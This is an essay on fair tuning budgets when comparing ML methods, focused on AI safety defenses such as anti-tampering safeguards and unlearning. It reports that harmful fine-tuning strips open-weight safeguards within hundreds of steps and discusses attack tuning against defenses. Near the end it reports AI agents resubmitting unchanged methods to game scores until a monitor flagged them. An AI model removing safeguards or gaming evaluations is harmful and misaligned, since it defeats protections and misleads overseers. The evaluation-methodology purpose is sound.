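Neutral comparisons are run by people who invented none of the methods. *Top-N Recommendation Algorithms* (2022) notes that neutral comparisons of recommender systems often find no clear winner across datasets. Schmidt and colleagues found the same for optimizers. Papers that introduce a method nearly always report a winner, so at least one of the two kinds of study must be unrepresentative.

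A new method may perform worse in a neutral comparison than in the paper that introduced it, and unequal tuning is only one possible reason. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in bioinformatics. Inventors can also choose datasets and competitors that suit their method, fix bugs in their own code more easily than in other people's, and report only the best of several variants. Luck contributes too, because a method with a lucky first result is more likely to be published. Neutral researchers may also tune an unfamiliar method badly, so a drop in their comparison is a reason to look at the tuning on both sides.

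### Safeguards tested by outsiders

Successful outside attacks on safeguards for open-weight models are less ambiguous, because inexperience with a defense would normally make an attack weaker.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, reviewed how long safeguards against harmful fine-tuning last. Developers often report that a model resists fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but in tests by other researchers, the best safeguards have lasted only around several hundred training steps, as far as Casper and colleagues know. Attackers can undo ordinary safety training and unlearning within dozens of steps.

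This looks like a gap of a factor of ten or more, but the two figures use different units. A training step normally processes a batch of examples, so

steps = examples × passes through the data / batch size

With 32 examples per step, one pass through 10,000 examples takes about 313 steps. A developer who reports resistance to 10,000 examples and an outsider who breaks the model after several hundred steps could therefore be describing the same result. Readers can't know the size of the gap unless they convert each claim separately.

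TAR provides better evidence because its developers' original claim of thousands of steps and their revised claim of hundreds use the same unit. But TAR is only one defense, and probably not a typical one, because researchers have more reason to attack prominent defenses and to publish when they succeed. Casper and colleagues' statement is an expert summary of the literature, not a systematic count, so it doesn't show what share of safeguards fail early. It also doesn't distinguish better-tuned attacks from new ones.

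For many released models, the developer has made no claim to compare. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models contain no tests of tampering. They knew of only one such model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a harmful fine-tuning test before release.

### Three unlearning papers from 2026

Researchers treat their baselines very differently across recent unlearning papers. The three papers below illustrate different practices but don't show how common each one is.

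In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) propose a two-stage addition to existing unlearning methods that lets a company prove it has removed someone's data. They test it on top of eleven methods and list each method's settings, which is more than most of the fault-prediction papers did. The methods largely share the same settings. For example, nine of the eleven use a learning rate of 0.00001 on the TOFU benchmark. The paper describes no search for these values.

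In the first stage of their own method, Tiwary and colleagues train a model until a score for provable removal passes a threshold. They normally make eight passes through the data, but if the model has not reached the threshold by then, they keep training it in rounds of eight. They make no comparable score-based adjustment to the baselines, although they do stop two of them early to avoid ruining the model.

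The results suggest that at least one baseline needed tuning. With GradDiff on an 8-billion-parameter model, the score for retained facts was 0.016 out of 1, so the model had lost almost everything it was supposed to keep. GradDiff weighted forgetting and retention equally (λ = 1 in the earlier notation). Raising λ is the obvious remedy, and Wang and colleagues had found that it helped on another model. Adding the new method raised the score to 0.778. Tuning GradDiff might have achieved part of that gain, but probably not all of it. The new method's second stage takes answers from the original model and rejects those that reveal the removed data, so it can preserve knowledge that the unlearned model has lost.

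In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tuned the baselines they compared with their method, DareU, which uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that a classifier can't trace back to the removed data. They tried four learning rates between 0.0001 and 0.0005 for the baselines. On a dataset of paper abstracts, the search selected 0.0001, the lowest rate tried, for gradient ascent, GradDiff and NPO, so an even lower rate might have worked better.

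DareU's settings suggest a wider search, though the paper doesn't describe one. Its learning rate on the abstracts was 0.0002, which was not among the four values for the baselines. Its batch size and number of update steps varied with the model and dataset. These values may come from systematic tuning, a few manual trials or memory limits on the hardware.

It is hard to say whether this affected the ranking. On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, DareU scored 0.816 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention, and the best baseline, GradDiff, scored 0.614. With Qwen3-8B, the gap was much smaller: DareU scored 0.797 and the best baseline scored 0.731. A modest improvement from tuning the baselines could matter with Qwen3-8B but would not close the gap with Llama-2-7B.

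*Learning What to Forget*, the third paper, tunes every method separately. This is the most even treatment of the three, but the paper's proposed method, ATWU, still has an advantage in any search. ATWU learns which words in a text carry the information to be removed and applies an existing unlearning loss mainly to those words. A hyperparameter, ρ, sets the share of words it selects. In the method's basic mathematical form, ρ = 1 selects every word and leaves the existing loss unchanged. ATWU therefore includes its baseline as a special case, as Booster does, so a thorough search over ρ will often score slightly better than the baseline by luck.

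The reported gains may still reflect more than luck. The words ATWU selects match the parts of the text known to contain the targeted information more closely than the words competing methods select. A longer search for a good forgetting score would not by itself produce that match, so the match supports the idea behind the method in a way a higher benchmark score alone could not.

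## Protocols for allotting tuning effort

Anyone who compares defenses has to decide how much to tune each defense and how much to tune the attacks. Researchers who study optimizers have worked out rules for dividing tuning effort among competing methods. These rules suit defenses fairly well but don't suit attacks, which need their own rule.

### Expected quality at a given budget

Giving every method the same number of trials and reporting its best score is the obvious way to be fair, but the number is arbitrary, and a method that wins with 20 trials may lose with five. In *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2020; often cited as Sivaprasad et al.) proposed reporting a method's expected score at every number of trials up to some maximum.

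"Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning" defines an optimizer as not just an update rule, the usual meaning, but an update rule together with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the rule's hyperparameters. The prior specifies which values to try and how often. Adam's inventors wrote that two of its settings must lie between 0 and 1 and should be close to 1, which is too vague for a search program. Under the same definition, Booster would be its training loss plus a distribution over λ, α and its other settings.

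The procedure, which they call "expected quality at budget", has four steps:

1. Draw many settings at random from the prior, run one trial with each, and store the scores in a library. The library should be much larger than the budgets of interest.
2. Simulate a search with a budget of B trials by picking B scores from the library at random and keeping the best.
3. Repeat the simulation many times and average the results.
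4. Do the same for other values of B, and plot the average against the budget.

Only the first step requires any training. One can also calculate the average exactly. If the N scores in the library run from the worst, v_1, to the best, v_N, then the best of B random draws is v_i or worse with probability (i/N)^B. The expected best score is therefore

Σ_i v_i · [(i/N)^B − ((i − 1)/N)^B]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in ten settings of defense E lets through 5% of attacks and the other nine let through 40%, while every setting of defense F lets through 20%. If a developer tries settings at random and keeps the best, E lets through 36.5% of attacks on average after one trial, 25.7% after five, and 9.3% after 20. E's average first falls below F's at the ninth trial, so a developer who can run only eight trials should choose F, and one who can run 20 should choose E.

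Teja S and colleagues applied the procedure to versions of SGD and Adam on nine tasks. Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the likeliest to give the best result at every budget. The SGD versions did about 20% worse with small budgets and about 10% worse with large ones. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters gave worse results at first, and came within 2 to 3% of tuning only the learning rate at the largest budgets. With unlimited trials the larger search could not have lost, because it includes the smaller one. (Choi and colleagues had found that it paid off with realistic budgets, but they chose their search spaces separately for each task.)

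The researchers overstate their case when they describe their protocol as entirely free of arbitrary human choices. To estimate the priors, they ran a wide random search on a set of benchmark tasks, kept the settings that came within 20% of the best result, and fitted a distribution to each hyperparameter. The search range and the 20% threshold were both human choices. Nearly all the tasks in the final comparison also came from the benchmark used to estimate the priors, and the budgets exclude the trials used for that estimation. An evaluation of defenses could avoid part of this problem by fitting the priors on one group of models and testing on another.

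### The AlgoPerf competition

The engineering association MLCommons runs AlgoPerf, a benchmark for training algorithms. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes its first competition, which drew 18 submissions from ten teams. Each submission had to train the same eight models, on the same data and hardware, to a preset level of performance as fast as possible.

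The organizers offered two sets of rules. Under external tuning, each team supplied one search space for all the tasks. The organizers drew five settings spread evenly across that space, ran them all, and counted only the one that reached the target fastest. They repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median, so that one lucky run could not decide the result. Under self-tuning, a submission got no separate trials and either used fixed settings or adjusted them during the run. Time spent adjusting counted toward its score, and the organizers allowed these submissions three times as long.

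Distributed Shampoo, a matrix-based optimizer, won with external tuning, training about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW. With self-tuning, only Schedule-Free AdamW beat the baseline, by about 8%. These averages treat a submission that missed a target as if it had reached it just after the time limit, which overstates the speed of unreliable methods. No submission reached the target on every task, and the winners did better mainly because they failed less often. Distributed Shampoo was the fastest on only two of the eight tasks.

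Schedule-Free AdamW with fixed settings was also about 10% faster than the externally tuned baseline on the seven tasks that both completed, even though the baseline got five tries at each. Good default settings can therefore help more than a handful of trials. Kasimbeg and colleagues recommend that anyone who publishes a training algorithm also publish a search space and a tuning procedure, ideally one that adapts to the user's budget. The inventor of a defense could do the same, so that later researchers who use it as a baseline know how to tune it.

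Such a competition requires a lot of computing time. The organizers also tested variants of six tasks, so each externally tuned submission needed 25 runs on each of 14 tasks, or 350 in total. Scoring one such submission took about 3,469 hours on a machine with eight GPUs, and the whole competition took about 49,240 hours. The organizers later proposed dropping the variants and repeating each study three times instead of five.

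In the latest round, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, compared 13 self-tuning submissions on nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW came first again. The runner-up was submitted as AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. But it phased in the slow average over 500,000 steps, and the tasks called for only about 8,000 to 113,000, so the average hardly took effect. The submission was in effect a well-tuned AdamW, and it scored 0.519. A version of AdEMAMix that did use the slow average scored 0.246 and came twelfth. If a paper had reported only the higher score, its readers would have credited the slow average with a result that came from good tuning.

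### Trials, computing time and human hours

Trials are easy to count and don't depend on the hardware, but the compute per trial can differ greatly between defenses. Twenty trials of SELENA, the privacy defense that trains 26 models per trial, require training 520 models, while 20 trials of RelaxLoss require training 20.

Equal computing time corrects for this, but it makes the result depend on how well the code is written. In the 2026 AlgoPerf round, one implementation of Muon scored 0.285 and another 0.423. Most of the gap came from better hyperparameters, but part came from dividing a slow calculation among the GPUs instead of repeating it on each one. A baseline with slow code would complete fewer trials in the same time, and researchers who propose a new defense seldom have much reason to speed up an old one.

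Computing effort can also be measured in several ways. Xu (2026), in *Survey of Optimizers*, lists training text, gradient calculations, arithmetic operations, elapsed time and memory, and notes that the choice among them can change which optimizer wins. For example, an optimizer that uses little memory may make no more progress per word of training text than AdamW, but still win because it leaves room for a much larger batch. The choice doesn't always matter, though. Teja S and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they repeated their analysis measuring effort in time instead of trials.

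Human hours are the measure of effort closest to the source of the bias, since researchers mostly favor their own method by thinking about it for longer. They are also the hardest to equalize, because people differ in skill, as Anand and colleagues' experiment showed, and much of the time spent on a baseline isn't tuning. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) mentions a well-known re-evaluation of published defenses in which rebuilding the defenses took five times as long as attacking them. At that ratio, a researcher who sets aside 40 hours for a baseline would have fewer than seven left for tuning after getting it to run.

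The most practical protocol is probably to fix either the number of trials or the computing time in advance and to record the hours spent on each method. The record would let readers see when one method had three months of attention and another had an afternoon, though it won't make the comparison equal.

### Objections to equal budgets

One objection to equal trial counts is that they penalize methods with more hyperparameters, since a search over seven hyperparameters covers its space more thinly than a search over three. The 2026 AlgoPerf study tested this by running 100 random settings of each of four optimizers on all nine tasks. The scores below are the time limit divided by the time needed to reach the target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better. For runs that did not reach the target, the researchers often estimated the time by extrapolation. A setting failed if its average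 was 0.20 or lower. One of the optimizers, DiLoCo, runs AdamW inside a second, slower loop of updates.

| Optimizer | Hyperparameters searched | Settings that failed | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| Muon | 5 | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

AdEMAMix had the most hyperparameters and failed most often. But DiLoCo had more hyperparameters than NAdamW and hardly ever failed, so the number of hyperparameters matters less than how much of the search space works. The best optimizer also depends on the budget. DiLoCo led for up to about five trials, then NAdamW and Muon overtook it. With all 100 trials, NAdamW was best if every task had to use the same setting, and Muon was best if each task could have its own.

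Giving a method extra trials for each extra hyperparameter would be a poor way to offset the penalty for having many, because it would reward inventors for adding more. Inventors can avoid the penalty by fixing the hyperparameters that matter least, as people do when they tune only Adam's learning rate. This is harder for a new defense, because nobody yet knows which hyperparameters matter. A plot of expected score against tuning budget at least shows whether such a defense is still improving at the largest budget.

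*Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* presents AlgoPerf's advantage for easily tuned methods as a deliberate feature. This makes sense for optimizers, since people constantly use them on new problems and often can't run a search. The argument is weaker for a safety defense, because a large developer can tune it once before releasing a model that millions of people will use. For that developer, a defense that needs 200 trials to work well may still be the right choice. Smaller developers who run the published recipe will care more about the result after one trial.

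Whoever picks the search space can still favor a method, and this is the hardest objection to meet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* found that a good search space has to suit the number of trials, and that SGD with momentum scored below AdamW largely because a good space for it was hard to construct. To set their reference results under the five-trial rules, the researchers drew on experiments that included tens of thousands of tuning trials. Much of what a five-trial contest measures is therefore knowledge that people gained beforehand.

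AlgoPerf lets each team choose the search space for its own method, so that nobody can handicap a rival. Researchers writing a paper on a new defense have no rival teams to choose search spaces for the baselines. They can ask the inventors of each baseline for a search space, or use a published one and widen it whenever the best value is at its edge.

### Why attacks need a different rule

Giving the defense and the attack 20 trials each may not be even-handed, because the two sides don't act at the same time. The developer must choose a defense before releasing the model, and attackers can then study the released model for as long as they like. There may be many attackers, and if one removes an open-weight model's safeguards, that person can share the result with everyone else.

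Tying the attack's tuning budget to the defense's would also give developers an incentive to tune their defenses less, because a less-tuned defense would face a weaker attack and could look more robust.

Evaluators should tune an attack against each defense, with the same effort for every defense, and that effort should be large. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary, who will spend whatever time it takes to develop the best possible attack. Since no evaluator can do that, evaluators need a rule for when to stop.

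#### Doubling the effort

Many attacks on image classifiers refine an altered image step by step. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original attack was too short and the defense's reported robustness was too high. Otherwise, the number of steps was probably sufficient. They also recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps to see whether it levels off. On common image benchmarks, the success rate of attacks with full access to the classifier generally leveled off within 100 or 1,000 steps, although one case took a million.

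With this check, nobody has to guess how much effort an attacker can put in. It also takes only about twice as much effort as the original attack.

One could apply the same idea to tuning by running another 40 attack trials after the first 40. The best of 80 random settings should beat the best of 40 by about 0.27 standard deviations on average, so a small rise is normal and only a larger one is a warning. The check can also miss rare successes. If one attack setting in 100 breaks the defense, all 40 extra trials will miss it 67% of the time.

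An attack can also stop improving because it is stuck. The 10-step attack that Li and colleagues used against TRADES failed because of gradient masking, and more steps of the same kind might not have helped. Carlini and colleagues therefore also call for attacks that work in different ways, and warn that several nearly identical ones add little.

The attack success rate may never level off when attackers can keep sending requests to a language model. In Feng and colleagues' formula, the share of requests that have still not succeeded after N attempts is proportional to N^(−α). Each doubling of N multiplies that share by 2^(−α), so with α = 0.4 it falls by about 24%. Evaluators of such a model have to stop at some arbitrary point, so they should publish the whole curve and say where it ends.

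#### Stating a limit

The alternative is to limit the claim with a threat model, which specifies what attackers want, know and can do. Carlini and colleagues consider the threat model part of the defense, because without one a claim of robustness is often either impossible to refute or trivially false. They also ask critics to respect the stated limits. An attack that exceeds them may be an important discovery, but it doesn't refute the original claim.

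A limited threat model lets developers get credit for partial protection. Tuning Booster showed a benefit only under TamperBench's weakened attack, so a rule that every attack must continue until it stops improving would have hidden that benefit.

Researchers may choose a limit because their defense survives it. A limit is credible only if something in the real world imposes it. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The owner of a fine-tuning service can cap the number of steps, but nobody can cap it for someone who has downloaded the weights.

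A threat model that limits what attackers know can be more believable than one that limits how long they keep trying. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) trains open-weight models so that they tend to answer dangerous requests with plausible but wrong information if someone strips out their refusals. Its threat model gives attackers the weights and lets them sample up to 64 answers to each request. It assumes that they have no other source of correct information and that the original, undefended model isn't public. On one model, an attack that combined 64 answers recovered a fully usable one for 8.3% of the requests, and some other models leaked considerably more. Whether the assumptions are realistic depends on the attackers being considered, but they clearly don't fit a model whose undefended version is already available.

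For models that stay on a company's servers, a stated limit on attack effort seems the better basis for a claim about a defense, provided the company enforces that limit. For open-weight models, evaluators should normally keep strengthening the attack until it stops improving, because real attackers can do the same.

### What a full comparison costs

Suppose researchers want to compare three defenses, each with 20 settings, and use 40 trials to tune an attack. To find the setting that does best against the strongest attack tuned against it, they would have to tune the attack separately for every setting. That takes 3 × 20 × 40 = 2,400 attack runs.

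The staged procedure in TamperBench suggests a way to use fewer runs. The researchers tune the attack once on the undefended model (40 runs), use that attack to choose a setting for each defense (60 runs), and then retune the attack on the three chosen settings (120 runs). This takes 220 runs, less than a tenth as many.

The shortcut saves a smaller share of total compute than of attack compute, because both methods require training 60 defended models. If training one model takes as much compute as ten attack runs, the full search takes the equivalent of 3,000 runs and the shortcut 820.

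The shortcut can pick the wrong setting. Suppose the fixed attack succeeds 10% of the time against setting A and 15% against setting B, but retuning the attack raises these rates to 60% and 25%. An evaluator using the shortcut would choose A and report 60%. That figure is accurate for A, but it makes the defense look much worse than it is with setting B. If a rival defense's best setting has a 40% attack success rate, the evaluator would rank the two defenses in the wrong order.

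The researchers could reduce this risk by keeping the three best settings of each defense for the final stage instead of only the best one. They could also choose the settings again using the strongest attack from the final stage, then retune the attack against the newly chosen settings.

| Procedure | Attack runs |
|---|---|
| Full nested search | 2,400 |
| Shortcut | 220 |
| Shortcut with a second round | 400 |
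| Shortcut that keeps three settings per defense | 460 |

In the example, keeping three settings would probably have saved B. A second round would help most if the first attack had failed for a peculiar reason that a retuned attack avoids. If each defense needs a different attack, the second round should use all three retuned attacks to choose the settings. This increases the runs for that stage from 60 to 180 and brings the total to 520.

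Even the full search favors settings whose attacks did poorly by chance, so the researchers should attack the three winning settings again with new seeds before they publish.

### Fixing the rules in advance

A tuning budget is easy to stretch once results come in, especially for a new defense that is doing badly. Researchers can guard against this by registering the search spaces, the number of trials and the rule for choosing a winner before they run anything.

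Russinovich registered the criteria a defended model had to meet, then tested eight models and reported that one had failed. One of the eight was released after he had frozen the training recipe and the test questions, so he could not have adjusted either to suit it. It is therefore a stronger test than the other seven, which he might have learned from while developing the method. Each attack also had to pass an acceptance check before he looked at how the defense had performed. Without this check, an attack that had gone wrong could count as a success for the defense.

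Registration has two weaknesses. It can't undo the tuning that inventors did while developing the defense. Researchers also can't fully specify a good attack in advance, because it has to respond to the particular defense. They could address the second weakness by registering a minimum attack and allowing any number of stronger ones later, while permitting no further changes to the defense. Later attacks could then only lower the defense's reported robustness.

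Outside testers remove the conflict of interest more directly, but there are few of them. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. They considered re-evaluation valuable even for defenses that had passed all the tests they recommended. A competition like AlgoPerf reduces the risk that outsiders will tune an unfamiliar method badly, because inventors supply the search space and organizers run the trials. A version for safety would need a third group that gets credit for breaking the defenses. Inventors can also make outside testing much faster by releasing their code and trained models, since rebuilding a defense takes so long.

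Checklists take the least effort but also achieve the least. In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask authors to investigate the attack's hyperparameters carefully, and they also advise reporting both the values and how they were chosen. They warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defenses don't.

A later version of *Learning to Defend by Learning to Attack* (2018) shows how authors can complete the checklist without revealing much. It answers the item on attack hyperparameters only by citing a figure, and it cites the same figure for two other items. A more useful checklist would require authors to report, for the defense, each baseline and each attack, the ranges searched, the number of trials, the computing time, and whether the best value was at the edge of its range. Readers could then see if, for example, the new defense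 was tuned 200 times and the baseline once.

### Automated researchers

AI agents can now do much of this tuning themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, in small open-weight models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, testing them on public benchmarks, and learning from each other's results. For seven of the problems, 28 experienced safety researchers also contributed 30 ideas. On each of the seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea.

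The agents got far more trials than the humans. For each problem, the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. The humans supplied about four ideas per problem and could not revise them after seeing the results. Each idea got three training runs with different seeds. If human and agent ideas had been equally good and independent, the agents would still have had the best idea on any given problem about 97% of the time, and on all seven problems about 82% of the time. In practice, the agents' later methods built on their earlier ones, which helped them further. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on the model's general abilities, which a second attempt might have fixed.

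Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the maximum biases the agents' score upward, and say they don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The top method for every problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so the agents' methods weren't just lucky, but this doesn't show whether the agents had better ideas than the humans.

In a fairer test from the same study, Chen and colleagues started 30 new agent runs from a human idea and let 30 others choose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. The agents could abandon the human idea, so this test isn't clean either, but it suggests that the agents' advantage came mostly from being able to try again.

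The unit of effort matters here too. At $150 an hour and up to eight hours per idea, the human ideas cost at most about $5,100 per problem. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, plus the GPUs. The humans may well have had the larger budget in money, but the agents had about 35 times as many trials.

AI agents could make equal tuning easier, or they could widen the gap in tuning effort. Researchers who can't spare a week to tune each baseline could assign an agent to every method, with the same instructions, hours and GPUs. The agents' logs would also show exactly how many trials were run, a count that hardly anyone keeps for human tuning. But the same researchers could have agents try 150 versions of their own defense over a weekend and run the baselines with published settings. Having agents gives researchers no incentive to choose the fairer option, and they would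 still have to pay for the GPU time to tune the baselines.

Even when agents do the tuning, equal hours might not mean equal tuning. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review that the agents normally start from, the agents' score on one problem fell from 29.4% to 20.7% of the possible improvement. The comparison used only one run per condition, but it suggests that agents do better when they have more earlier work to draw on. An agent could therefore tune a well-known baseline more skillfully than a defense that only one paper has described, which would reverse the usual bias.

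Agents also exploit luck. A monitoring program flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a better score. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the flagged methods reached the top three for its problem. As with people, the remedy is to count every run and retest the winner on fresh data. Chen and colleagues also had the agents describe each method in writing before training it, and froze the text so that nobody could revise the reasoning to fit the result.

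Attackers can use agents too. If an agent can run an attack sweep for a few dollars an hour plus GPU time, an evaluation with 40 attack trials will be less informative about the real risk than it was when a person had to set up each trial. Evaluators will have to raise the attack budget as searching gets cheaper, even when the budget for comparing defenses stays the same.
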